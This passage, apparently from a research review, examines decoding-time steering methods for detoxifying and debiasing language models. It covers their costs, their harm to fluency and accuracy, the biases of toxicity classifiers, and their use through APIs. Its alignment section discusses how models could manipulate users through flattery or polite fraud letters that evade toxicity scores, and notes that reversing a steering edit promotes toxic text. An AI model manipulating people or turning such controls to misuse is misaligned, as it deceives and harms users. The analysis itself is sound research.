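| GPT-2 Large | UDDIA, against toxicity | 22.64 | 1,580 |
| GPT-2 | none | 11.35 | 39.80 |
| GPT-2 | A-INLP, adaptive weight | 18.40 | 117,000,000 |
| GPT-2 | UDDIA, against gender bias | 12.66 | 1,963 |

DExperts raised the perplexity of generated text by about a quarter and perplexity on held-out text by a factor of about 2,000. When UDDIA was used to reduce toxicity, the generated text had lower perplexity than the unsteered model's, but perplexity on held-out text was about 70 times higher.

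Truncation probably explains part of the gap for DExperts, which discards unlikely tokens before it steers. The held-out calculation must have used the full vocabulary, because truncation would almost certainly have given some words in the articles zero probability and made the perplexity infinite. The perplexity of 45,707 was therefore measured on a distribution that DExperts does not sample from in practice.

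UDDIA's output perplexity is low because, when a text's perplexity exceeds a threshold, UDDIA generates it again with a smaller edit. It therefore selects for the same quality that the test measures. In a smaller experiment, output perplexity was 22.40 with this step and 47.08 without it. The step has no effect on held-out perplexity, because the model does not generate text in that test.

The A-INLP results are doubtful. The method's formula mixes the projected distribution with the original one, so every token keeps at least $1-\mu$ of its original probability, where $\mu$ is the mixing weight. Held-out perplexity therefore cannot exceed the original model's 39.80 divided by $1-\mu$, which is about 100 for a fixed weight of 0.6 and about 133 for 0.7. Yang and colleagues report 3,622 and 39,656 for these weights, so their calculation cannot have followed the published formula.

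The same problem may have affected the text generated by their version of A-INLP, which often repeated phrases such as "highly skilled". Three annotators rated its fluency at an average of 2.03 out of 5, compared with 4.03 for GPT-2, whereas Liang and colleagues' annotators had noticed almost no loss of clarity. Yet A-INLP's language modelling score on StereoSet was 68.74, hardly different from GPT-2's 68.85. That test only compares given continuations, so a model that generates poor text can still do well on it.

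### The experiment behind the claim about other tasks

The 2022 paper that Yi and colleagues cite for the claim about other tasks mainly studied further training on non-toxic text. For comparison, Wang, Ping and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, also tested three methods that work during generation, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

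- Word banning blocks a list of swearwords and slurs.
- Rejection sampling draws up to four continuations and stops at the first non-toxic one. If all four are toxic, it returns the least toxic.
- DExperts uses an expert trained on non-toxic web text and an anti-expert trained on 150,000 toxic web documents.

Accuracy was measured on nine tasks without worked examples. The tasks covered question answering, reading comprehension, common sense, logical inference, word meanings and predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity was measured on held-out text of the same kind as the model's original training data.

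| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation | Held-out perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 43% | 10.40 | 54.7% |
| Further training on the model's own non-toxic text | 37% | 11.19 | 54.4% |
| Word banning | 56% | infinite | 54.3% |
| Rejection sampling | 39% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| DExperts | 18% | 19.87 | 46.2% |
| Training on its own text, plus DExperts | 14% | 20.21 | 44.9% |

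DExperts reduced toxicity much more than any other single method, but it lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. The paper's text gives the loss as 9.4%, but its table lists that figure for DExperts combined with further training. The steered model was slightly less accurate than an unsteered model a tenth of its size, which scored 46.7%. Guessing would score about 37%, because eight of the nine tasks have two to four options. DExperts therefore removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

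Wang and colleagues also saw held-out perplexity rise when they used only the non-toxic passages. The rise therefore can't be due only to the model finding toxic passages less likely, as a detoxified model should.

Word banning did not reduce accuracy. Its perplexity was infinite only because the held-out text contains at least one banned word. Rejection sampling, which is not output rectification, does not change the token probabilities, so it could not have changed accuracy or perplexity.

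The paper therefore supports the claim of harm only for one method, with one pair of experts, on one model, and not for output rectification methods in general. Yi and colleagues also describe the effect of output rectification as limited. That description fits word banning, which did not measurably harm accuracy in this experiment, but DExperts did harm it.

Further training was harmless at this size, but it lowered accuracy on a model with 530 billion parameters. Three passes over that model's own non-toxic text lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 62.6%. Five passes lowered it to 58.8% and still left a 39% chance of a toxic continuation. Wang and colleagues did not test DExperts on the larger model, so the advantage of training may be smaller than it appears from the comparison at 1.3 billion parameters.

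### DExperts on larger models

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, tested DExperts on OPT, Falcon and Llama-2 models with about seven billion parameters each. They used the version with only an anti-expert, which they made by training a copy of each model on about 25,000 examples of hate speech. They measured task accuracy with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%.

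UniDetox is a training method. It generates 640 short texts by contrasting GPT-2 XL with a toxic copy, then trains other models on those texts. The table gives its results at the higher of the two learning rates that Lu and colleagues tried.

| Model | Method | Chance of a toxic continuation | Output perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | none | 0.68 | 17.30 | 34.36% |
| OPT-6.7B | DExperts | 0.44 | 28.19 | 35.40% |
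| OPT-6.7B | UniDetox | 0.13 | 10.62 | 30.18% |
| Falcon-7B | none | 0.44 | 10.69 | 39.32% |
| Falcon-7B | DExperts | 0.11 | 28.71 | 37.88% |
| Falcon-7B | UniDetox | 0.17 | 7.85 | 33.96% |
| Llama-2-7B | none | 0.42 | 8.56 | 41.74% |
| Llama-2-7B | DExperts | 0.26 | 9.91 | 39.71% |
| Llama-2-7B | UniDetox | 0.14 | 7.70 | 36.25% |

DExperts changed accuracy by −2.0 to +1.0 points. On Falcon, it reduced toxicity by three quarters, about as much as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, while accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. On the chat version of Llama-2, accuracy rose from 43.44% to 43.76%. Training with UniDetox reduced accuracy more on all three models in the table, with losses of 4.2 to 5.5 points.

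Output perplexity was a poor measure of these accuracy losses. DExperts nearly tripled it on Falcon but hardly changed it on Llama-2, where accuracy fell further. UniDetox lowered perplexity on every model in the table but reduced accuracy the most. Its text was also less varied, which helps explain the lower perplexity.

The experiment favours DExperts in two ways. Lu and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept output perplexity close to UniDetox's worst result, so they did not test the strongest steering. MMLU also requires the model only to rank a few given answers, so an edit that leaves their order unchanged does not lower the score, even if it would make a written explanation worse.

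Another steering method, LM-Steer, had more varied results. It multiplies the token vectors by a learned matrix, which has the same effect on the logits as multiplying the hidden state by a matrix. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.9 points on Llama-2, 3.5 on OPT and 4.6 on Falcon. On Llama-2 it also reduced toxicity more than DExperts did, leaving a 0.19 chance of a toxic continuation.

Steering therefore harms performance on other tasks in some cases, but the harm varies widely. Proxy-tuning improves a large model's arithmetic by adding one model's logits to another's, so this operation does not inevitably cause harm.

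### Why steering affects unrelated text

DExperts applies its contrast at every token, whether or not the text could become toxic. Suppose an exam question has two plausible answers, and the base model gives the right one a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The expert gives them 0.45 and 0.55, and the anti-expert gives them 0.55 and 0.45. This difference has nothing to do with toxicity and may be noise from training two models on different comments. At a steering strength of 2, the right answer's probability falls to 0.40, and the model gets the question wrong.

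This kind of steering is therefore harmful to other tasks to the extent that the experts differ in ways unrelated to the attribute.

Yang and colleagues attribute DExperts' high held-out perplexity to training the experts on online comments, which are unlike the web pages that GPT-2 learned from. Wang and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Training their model on non-toxic comments raised held-out perplexity to 11.51, compared with 10.40 after training on non-toxic web text. When they trained the experts on web text, DExperts only doubled held-out perplexity, although their model and test articles also differed from Yang and colleagues'.

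But the explanation is incomplete, because shared patterns in the two experts' predictions cancel out. This leaves the difference between toxic and non-toxic comments, plus the experts' errors on words that are rare in comments, such as technical terms and names in Wikipedia articles. The steering strength multiplies these errors.

Self-debiasing also acts at every token, but it raised held-out perplexity only moderately in Schick and colleagues' test, perhaps because its multiplier has an upper limit. When Yang and colleagues used it to reduce gender bias, however, the model's language modelling score on StereoSet fell from 68.85 to 49.15, about what random choices would score.

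A projection can have a similar problem when the text differs from the data it was trained on. Yang and colleagues applied A-INLP to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that mention a man or a woman, and output perplexity rose from 24.57 to 87.04. They suspect the projection matrix did not generalise to these prompts, though their implementation of the method may also be the cause.

### Steering only when necessary

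If most of the damage comes from editing tokens that don't need it, a program could check each token first and leave most of them alone. Yang and colleagues tried this with UDDIA on 1,000 openings, generating five continuations of each.

| When the edit applies | Chance of a toxic continuation | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| At every token | 4.0% | 47.08 |
| Only when a classifier's toxicity estimate exceeds a threshold | 14.3% | 37.57 |
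| At every token, with a smaller edit if the text is too surprising | 4.3% | 22.40 |

The threshold made the text more fluent but more than tripled the chance of toxicity. Yang and colleagues suggest that toxic content often spans many tokens, and that the classifier is not accurate enough to determine when to steer. It also evaluates only the text so far, so steering may start too late.

Adjusting the size of the edit for each text as a whole worked much better, but it requires generating some texts several times. It also relies on perplexity to decide which texts need a smaller edit. Perplexity is only a moderate guide to fluency, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.41 in Yang and colleagues' data.

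For gender bias, the program applies a threshold at each token, editing only when the predicted tokens fit one gender better than the other by more than a set amount. Annotators rated the steered text 3.82 out of 5 for fluency, close to GPT-2's 4.03, and its average bias rating fell from 3.60 to 2.88 on a five-point scale. Held-out perplexity still rose from 39.80 to 1,963, so the threshold did not prevent the edit from affecting ordinary text.

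A newer method decides when to stop by scoring finished continuations. Saglam and Kalogerias call it TIDE, short for test-time iterative detoxification via embeddings. It makes small changes to the vectors that represent the words of the opening, and leaves the model's calculation of token probabilities as it is, so it is not output rectification in the strict sense. Each round works as follows:

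1. The model generates a continuation, and an external classifier scores its toxicity.
2. If the score is below 0.5, the program stops.
3. Otherwise, it adds random noise to the opening's vectors $N$ times, generates a continuation each time and scores them all.
4. It estimates from these scores which direction lowers toxicity, takes a small step that way and starts again.

If $X$ is the matrix of word vectors, $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity of the resulting continuation, $U_i$ a matrix of random noise and $\nu$ the size of the noise, the estimated gradient is

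$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\nu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\nu}\,U_i$$

The estimate shifts towards noise that raises toxicity, and the program then moves the vectors in the opposite direction. Limiting how far the vectors can turn from their original directions helps keep the text fluent. The changes are so small that the altered vectors still decode to the original words.

Saglam and Kalogerias compared TIDE with other methods on 1,199 difficult openings. They used GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 0.1, so the model nearly always generated the most probable token.

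| Method | Share of openings with a toxic continuation | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| SASA, strongest setting | 62.1% | 4.20 |
| GeDi | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, weakest setting shown | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| RAD, strongest setting | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 5.53 |

DExperts and SASA kept the text fluent here only because they barely changed it. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that at such a low temperature, SASA's adjustments are too small to displace the most probable token. Losses in fluency, task performance or speed are therefore informative only alongside the size of the steering effect.

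TIDE produced far less toxic text than RAD at about the same perplexity. However, Perspective API both guided TIDE and measured the result, which gave TIDE an advantage because it continues until the Perspective score is low enough. TIDE still had lower toxicity at similar perplexity when a different classifier measured the result. These tests do not establish whether stopping early protects accuracy on other tasks, and Yang and colleagues leave the same question about UDDIA to future work.

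### Computing time and memory

Yang and colleagues timed several methods on GPT-2 Large in two experiments. The unsteered model ran at a different speed in each, so the table gives its speed beside each method's.

| Method | Extra work per token | Seconds per token | Unsteered model | Memory in gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.03–0.05 | same | 4.5 |
| Self-debiasing | one pass with the encouraging line | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
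| A-INLP | one projection and a second softmax | 0.06 | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| GeDi | two passes of a smaller guide | 0.03 | 0.03 | 5.3 |
| DExperts, large experts | one pass of each expert | 0.10 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| UDDIA, against toxicity | repeated forward and backward passes | 0.59–0.70 | 0.03 | 5.4 |
| PPLM | 3 to 10 forward and backward passes | 1.40 | 0.03 | 5.6 |

An extra pass does not always take extra time. Self-debiasing runs the model twice, but a graphics processor can do both runs at once. This becomes harder with several attributes. The figure for GeDi looks too favourable, because Krause and colleagues measured a slowdown of more than half with GPT-2 XL.

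DExperts took about three times as long as the unsteered model, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' measurement. It also needed more than twice the memory, because both experts were as large as the base model. Smaller experts add much less computation. Two experts with 124 million parameters each add about a third to the computation of a 774-million-parameter base model, and two with 7 billion each add about a fifth to that of a 70-billion-parameter model.

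Backward passes are hard to run on large models because they keep many intermediate results in memory. According to Wang and colleagues, a model with 530 billion parameters needs 16 graphics processors to generate text but 280 to run a backward pass. This rules out PPLM for most users of such a model.

TIDE avoids backward passes by generating many more continuations. With the 16 noisy versions that Saglam and Kalogerias used for Llama-3.1-8B, each round generates 17 continuations of 20 tokens. The average number of rounds was at most 3.17 in each of their tests. A processor can generate the continuations within a round together, but the rounds have to run one after another. TIDE took roughly 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD. At a temperature of 1, the scores are noisier and TIDE needs still more continuations, although it eliminated all toxic outputs at that setting.

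Steering can also require hours of computing before generation starts. Lu and colleagues needed 23.5 hours on one graphics processor to train anti-experts for GPT-2 XL, OPT, Falcon and Llama-2, because each anti-expert was a full-sized toxic copy of its model. Training LM-Steer's matrices for the same four models took 2.7 hours. UniDetox took 4.4 hours, and a model trained that way then runs at its normal speed.

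Each base model may also need its own steering strength. With only an anti-expert, a strength of 1.8 gave an output perplexity of 25.92 for OPT and 69.27 for GPT-2 XL. Lu and colleagues ended up using a strength of 0.1 on GPT-2 XL, which lowered the chance of a toxic continuation only from 0.41 to 0.37.

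## Whether the measured attribute is the intended value

A steering method could run fast, keep the model's output fluent and do no harm to other tasks, yet still not make the model behave as people want. Most experiments report a score for one attribute, and a better score means the model is better aligned only if several assumptions hold.

Yi and colleagues measure alignment with a formula that helps to lay out these assumptions:

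$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x\mid c)}\left[\sum_i P(v_i\mid x)\right]$$

Here $c$ is a prompt, $x$ is the model's response, and $v_i$ is a value such as fairness or harmlessness. The formula adds up the probabilities that a response satisfies each value, then averages over responses and prompts. Steering against toxicity aligns a model in this sense if:

- toxicity stands for the value, so that a non-toxic text is a harmless one
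- the score measures toxicity correctly
- it is enough to improve the score of each text separately.

Yi and colleagues warn that optimising an easily measured substitute for a goal can produce models that only seem aligned. They also describe the early steering methods as narrow.

### What a toxicity score measures

Most of the detoxification results come from Perspective API, which defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic when it scores 0.7 than when it scores 0.5, but the higher-scoring text is not necessarily more offensive. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) argues that the score does not correspond even to the level of agreement among annotators. Average maximum toxicity,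 the usual measure in steering experiments, is therefore hard to interpret as an amount of harm.

Welbl and colleagues tested whether people agree with toxicity scores after detoxification. They tried three methods with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The first trained the model only on the 22% of web documents with the lowest toxicity scores. The second sampled up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as clearly non-toxic, or the least toxic if none passed. The third was PPLM, the only output rectification method of the three. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, according to Perspective API.

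| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training on filtered text | 41% | 17% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Choosing among continuations | 31% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per model. Average human ratings of toxicity also fell, and they ranked the models in mostly the same order as the automatic scores. The automatic score is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two methods removes more toxicity.

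Perspective API's toxicity score is much less reliable for individual texts from a detoxified model. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, human raters found far fewer toxic texts than the scores predicted, and the gap widened with stronger detoxification. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective API rated as probably toxic were not toxic according to the raters.

Even a classifier whose error rates stay the same would show this pattern. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 80 of them and 18 harmless texts, so 82% of its flags are correct. If steering leaves only 10 toxic texts, it flags 8 of them and about 20 harmless ones, so only 29% are correct. Lowering the score further then mostly suppresses harmless text.

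The false alarms also fall unevenly on different groups. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30.2% of the continuations with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues also gave the models openings from tweets in African American English and in White-Aligned English, their term for the dialect associated with white speakers. Perspective API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of the African American English openings and 59% of the others. After training on filtered text, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters gave the two groups similar average toxicity ratings, 0.11 and 0.10 before the filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after it. With only 100 texts per group, however, this test could have missed a small difference.

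Some of Perspective API's errors come from using it on generated text, when it was trained on comments from online discussions. Experiments often cut continuations off after 20 tokens, which can leave part of a harmless word that looks like an insult. The classifier also scores text without context, so a sentence gets the same score whoever writes it and wherever it appears. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), its accuracy on a newer toxicity dataset was no better than chance.

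Researchers still rely on Perspective API. *SGM* (2025), which detoxifies models that handle both images and text, uses it to compare methods. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses it on seven models while noting its biases across languages and contexts. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026), which steers sentiment, toxicity, politeness and political stance, compares its toxicity results with scores that DExperts obtained in 2021. *Bye Bye Perspective API* adds that Perspective API's developers did not announce when they retrained the classifier, which makes old and new scores harder to compare.

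Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rerun the older experiments with the original measure. A language model could replace the API. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) had language models rate posts on a five-point scale and found that their ratings correlated fairly strongly with human ratings. Such a model may have similar biases, though. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six current models, and all of them preferred standard American English to African American English.

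### Whose language becomes less likely

When a steering method uses a biased classifier, the bias affects what the model writes, not only how its output is scored. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this by detoxifying a medium-sized GPT-2 in four ways: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. All four methods relied on the same labelled set of online comments to define toxicity.

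The researchers then measured the detoxified models' perplexity on non-toxic tweets. One set was in African American English, a second contained White-Aligned English equivalents, and a third contained 1,000 tweets that mentioned a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned English tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. The unsteered model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. As the researchers raised GeDi's exponent, this ratio rose to almost 400.

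Much of this effect comes from the labels. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of minority groups appear in them unusually often. A classifier or guide model then learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity.

Suppose a harmless dialect word is four times as common in comments labelled toxic as in the others. If both classes are equally likely beforehand, GeDi gives the word a 0.2 probability of being non-toxic, compared with 0.5 for a word that is equally common in both. Steering with an exponent of 1 then makes the dialect word 2.5 times less likely relative to the other word, and an exponent of 3 makes it about 16 times less likely. Stronger steering therefore magnifies errors in the labels as well as the intended effect.

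Perplexity may exaggerate the harm to generated text, because it counts words that truncation would have removed anyway. Xu and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers compare how the detoxified models and GPT-2 continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but text quality was consistently lower after openings in African American English. Raters preferred GeDi for staying on topic half as often after these openings as after those in White-Aligned English. In one example, GeDi continued a story in White-Aligned English with an ordinary clause, but continued the same story in African American English with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

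Perplexity can also hide a bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) on a text of $n$ tokens rises by no more than

$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

Suppose a filter accepts one in ten texts about actresses and all other texts. Texts about actresses become ten times rarer relative to the rest, but for one of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 0.023, so perplexity rises by about 2%. A small difference in perplexity between groups is therefore not good evidence of fairness, although a large one is good evidence of bias.

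Developers may not want some of the text that a detoxified model loses. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model should not use slurs that a minority has reclaimed, because the model does not belong to that minority, although they accept that some applications need a different rule. Whether to exclude these slurs is a decision about values that a toxicity score cannot settle. Excluding them also would not justify worse answers to harmless tweets.

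Equalising a measure between groups does not guarantee that anyone benefits. In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) applied INLP to a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. The gender gap fell from 15.65 to 12.11 percentage points, but accuracy also fell, from 80.58% to 78.90% for women and from 78.70% to 76.77% for men. Zhu and colleagues propose that debiasing should narrow the gap without leaving the disadvantaged group worse off.

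The 2026 study of African American English shows that steering can also reduce this kind of harm. It changed six models' internal activations to weaken their preference for standard English. On every model, this reduced bias more than a fine-tuning method did, and the researchers found no evidence that it harmed unrelated abilities. When the preceding text was in African American English, the steered models chose a continuation in that dialect 50.1% to 66.2% of the time, so their preference for standard English was still substantial. Unlike Xu and colleagues' study, this one targeted dialect itself. The two results suggest that much of the damage comes from steering by a badly measured attribute.

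### Less toxic but not less biased

Even an accurate score for each text would miss most social bias. A story about a female nurse can be unobjectionable, but if a model makes nearly every woman a nurse and nearly every man a doctor, the bias is in the difference between its stories about women and its stories about men. Yang and colleagues likewise treat toxicity as a property of a text and bias as a difference between the distributions of text about different groups.

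They report that detoxified models can be more biased than the original, while debiased models remain toxic. Their joint method, UDDIA, treats both problems as a dependence between the words and an attribute $a$, which it measures by mutual information. For one token $w$, ignoring the context, this is

$$I(w;a) = \sum_w P(w)\sum_a P(a\mid w)\log\frac{P(a\mid w)}{P(a)}$$

The inner sum is zero if knowing the token does not change the probability of the attribute. A second term accounts for the effect of the context.

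The choice of $P(a)$ determines what the method penalises. For gender, Yang and colleagues give both groups a probability of 0.5, which favours a distribution midway between those for the two groups. If "nurse" has a 0.9 probability of being associated with women, its inner sum is 0.37, compared with 0 for a neutral word, and the method can lower the total by making "nurse" less likely. For toxicity, they set the probability of toxic text close to 0, which favours the non-toxic distribution. If that probability is 0.01, a token with a 50% chance of being toxic has an inner sum of 1.61, so the method penalises it heavily.

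The program can add the attributes' losses together if the attributes are independent, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that attributes such as gender and profession are not independent in real text. During generation, the program lowers the combined loss by adjusting the constants that each layer of the model adds to its calculations. For toxicity, it uses PPLM's loss instead of the mutual-information formula, and the two agree only under certain conditions.

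The researchers tested GPT-2 Large on 175 openings that mention a man or a woman, each paired with a gender-swapped version. The gaps in the table are differences between the two versions, and regard measures how favourably a text portrays a person.

| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation | Regard gap | Toxicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.81 | 20.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 52.6% | 0.77 | 25.1 |
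| PPLM | 70.9% | 0.73 | 27.4 |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 0.87 | 20.0 |
| UDDIA, against toxicity | 28.3% | 1.14 | 24.6 |
| Self-debiasing, against gender bias | 60.0% | 0.85 | 29.7 |
| A-INLP | 36.0% | 0.40 | 35.4 |
| UDDIA, against gender bias | 40.0% | 0.56 | 30.9 |
| UDDIA, against both | 10.0% | 0.24 | 15.4 |

The debiased models clearly remained toxic, with a 36% to 60% chance of producing toxic text. The evidence that detoxification increases bias is weaker. DExperts raised the regard gap from 0.81 to 0.87, but slightly reduced the toxicity gap. With 175 pairs, the rise in the regard gap could be due to chance. PPLM and further training reduced the regard gap but widened the toxicity gap. The clearest increase in the regard gap came from UDDIA when it steered against toxicity alone.

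The joint version had the best result in every column. On 10,000 non-toxic openings, it lowered the chance of toxic text to 6.5%, versus 18.9% for the version steered only against toxicity. The two goals therefore did not conflict in these tests once the method targeted both. However, UDDIA makes ordinary human text far less likely. The main risk is that a method will not address whatever its objective leaves out. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, UDDIA avoided a racial stereotype by describing a Black person as a plantation manager, which they considered anti-stereotypical but still offensive.

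### Aligning behaviour and aligning intent

A good score on every text would also not be enough, because it doesn't account for how the model arrives at its text. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes behaviour alignment, which means creating a system that does what a person wants, from intent alignment, which means creating one that tries to do what the person wants, even if it sometimes fails through lack of ability.

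Yi and colleagues count output rectification as behaviour alignment, and reinforcement learning from human feedback as partly intent alignment. They are right that editing token probabilities does not change a model's aims, if it has any. But Kenton and colleagues define behaviour alignment more broadly, as intent alignment plus competence, so Yi and colleagues' classification can make it look like the easier problem when it is not. Lowering toxicity changes only one feature of behaviour, while fully aligned behaviour would also include honest answers, sensible advice and good conduct in unfamiliar situations.

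The line between steering and fine-tuning is also less clear than the classification implies. Reward-guided steering and reinforcement learning can have the same target distribution. If both reached it, they would produce every response with the same probability, so no test of their text could show that only one had the right intent. Any difference in intent would have to be internal. Kenton and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to define an AI system's intent mathematically, and that it is unclear whether current systems have any. The practical case against relying on steering is therefore stronger when it rests on behaviour that the scores don't capture rather than on intent.

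A harmful plan can be written in polite words. For example, someone might ask a model to write a letter persuading an elderly man to move his savings to a new account, which belongs to a thief. The letter thanks him for his loyalty, apologises for the inconvenience and kindly asks him to act today.

Every token in the letter passes a toxicity test. FUDGE's estimated probability that the finished text will be non-toxic stays close to 1 throughout, so multiplying by it changes almost nothing. Even a perfect forecast would not make the letter less likely. If 2% of the base model's responses to this request are toxic, exact sampling removes them and multiplies the probability of every other response, including this letter, by about 1.02. DExperts might make the letter more likely, since courteous words are probably more common in its non-toxic training text than in its toxic training text.

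The methods can use any attribute that a classifier can estimate, so they could steer against fraud instead of toxicity, which would catch some of these letters. But a real bank could send an identical letter for an honest reason. A score that depends only on the response would be the same for both letters, and the formula from Yi and colleagues has this limitation too. A classifier that also reads the request could tell the letters apart if the user reveals the plan. If the user hides the plan, fine-tuning does not reveal it either.

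Kenton and colleagues describe a related problem that can arise even when users are honest. They call a system's message manipulative if it bypasses a person's reasoning, creates a faulty belief or feeling, or puts the person under pressure, and so gets a response that benefits the system in terms of its training objective. Charm, praise and superficial sympathy can do this without offensive language. Steering towards a learned preference score can have the same problem, because people may rate answers higher when the answers flatter them.

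Low toxicity scores for current models are therefore limited evidence of safety. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) used Perspective API to score the toxicity of responses to jailbreaks. Most models scored low, and the researchers concluded that current designs are generally effective at minimising toxic output. But a model that politely explained how to commit a crime could also get a low score.

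### The case for a narrow control

A narrow control can still be useful. The operator of a public chatbot may only want fewer insults, which doesn't require determining what the model intends. Human raters found less toxicity after steering in experiments by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, so the benefit is not just an artifact of automatic scoring.

Welbl and colleagues stress that the right standard depends on the application and the audience. A tool for children needs different settings from a tool for historians who study racist propaganda. Steering is useful here because an operator can change its strength without training a new model. The same control also allows misuse, since reversing the sign of an edit pushes text towards the attribute it was meant to suppress.

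Welbl and colleagues expect less biased classifiers to reduce the harm to minority groups. They recommend testing separately for different kinds of toxicity and comparing the model's losses across topics and dialects. An operator who wants fewer insults would also need people to rate the steered text, because the automatic score becomes less reliable as the steering succeeds.

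## Which methods work on a model reached only through an API

OpenAI and other companies offer their strongest models only through an API (application programming interface), where a customer's program sends a prompt and gets back text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. The customer has no copy of the model to work on. Yi and colleagues write that output rectification involves no training and is compatible with any model, which would make it suitable for these black-box models. But a method that needs no training may still need access to the model's internals.

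### Training without retraining

These methods don't change the base model's weights, but some need additional trained models. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that DExperts does. A customer with only API access can still train the expert and anti-expert that DExperts uses, because any suitable text will do.

Training the helper costs more when it has to learn from the base model's own output. For FUDGE, Yang and Klein generated 10 million samples with GPT-2, which they could run themselves, but an API customer pays for every token. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Generating 10 million samples of 20 tokens each would cost $8,000 with Astra or $2,000 with Sol, plus the cost of the prompts and any reasoning tokens.

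### Four levels of access

The table shows which methods can run at each level of access. Someone with access to the hidden states normally has the weights too, so they can compute everything in the columns further right.

| Method | Hidden states | All logits | A few top probabilities | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (A-INLP) | Yes | In principle | No | No |
| PPLM | Yes, with gradients | No | No | No |
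| FUDGE | Yes | Yes | Listed tokens only | No |
| DExperts | Yes | Yes | Listed tokens only | No |
| Self-debiasing | Yes | Yes | Listed tokens only | No |
| Reward-guided decoding | Yes | Yes | Listed tokens only | No |

PPLM needs a backward pass through the model, so it can't run without the weights, even though Yi and colleagues describe it as modifying the model's output.

Projection edits the hidden state, but in principle it could be done using the logits of all tokens instead. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and a vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has numbers, so the full set of logits normally contains the same information. Removing a direction from the hidden state then corresponds to a linear edit of the logits. This has little practical value for customers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Stealing Part of a Production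 Language Model* that they knew of no production model whose API returned all the logits.

FUDGE, DExperts and most reward-guided methods multiply the base model's probabilities by factors that the customer can compute separately. They need only these probabilities from the base model, and they can work with a short list of them. Some reward-guided methods, such as SASA, also need the base model's hidden states.

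Self-debiasing compares two lists of likely tokens, one for the ordinary text and one for the text with the encouraging line. It does little harm if a token on the first list is missing from the second. Suppose the least likely token on the second list has a probability of 0.01, so any missing token has at most that probability. If the missing token had a probability of 0.03 in the ordinary text, it became less likely and keeps its full weight. If it had 0.005, it rose by at most 0.005, and with a decay constant of 10 its multiplier is at least 0.95.

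ROSE divides by a token's probability under the reverse prompt, so a missing token is a bigger problem. With a steering strength of 0.5, a token gets ten times the weight at a probability of 0.0001 that it gets at 0.01.

All methods that reweight tokens outside the provider's servers must also send a new request for every token, because the next distribution depends on the token just chosen. For a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer, the program would send about 105,000 input tokens, which would cost about 21 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $2 per million, before any saving from caching. An ordinary request for the same answer would cost about a third of a cent. These methods also need an API that can continue a partly written answer, which not all APIs can do.

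### Matching vocabularies

DExperts needs three models that share a vocabulary, but models often divide text into tokens differently. In an example from OpenAI's help page on logit bias, "time" has one token number at the start of a text and another after a space.

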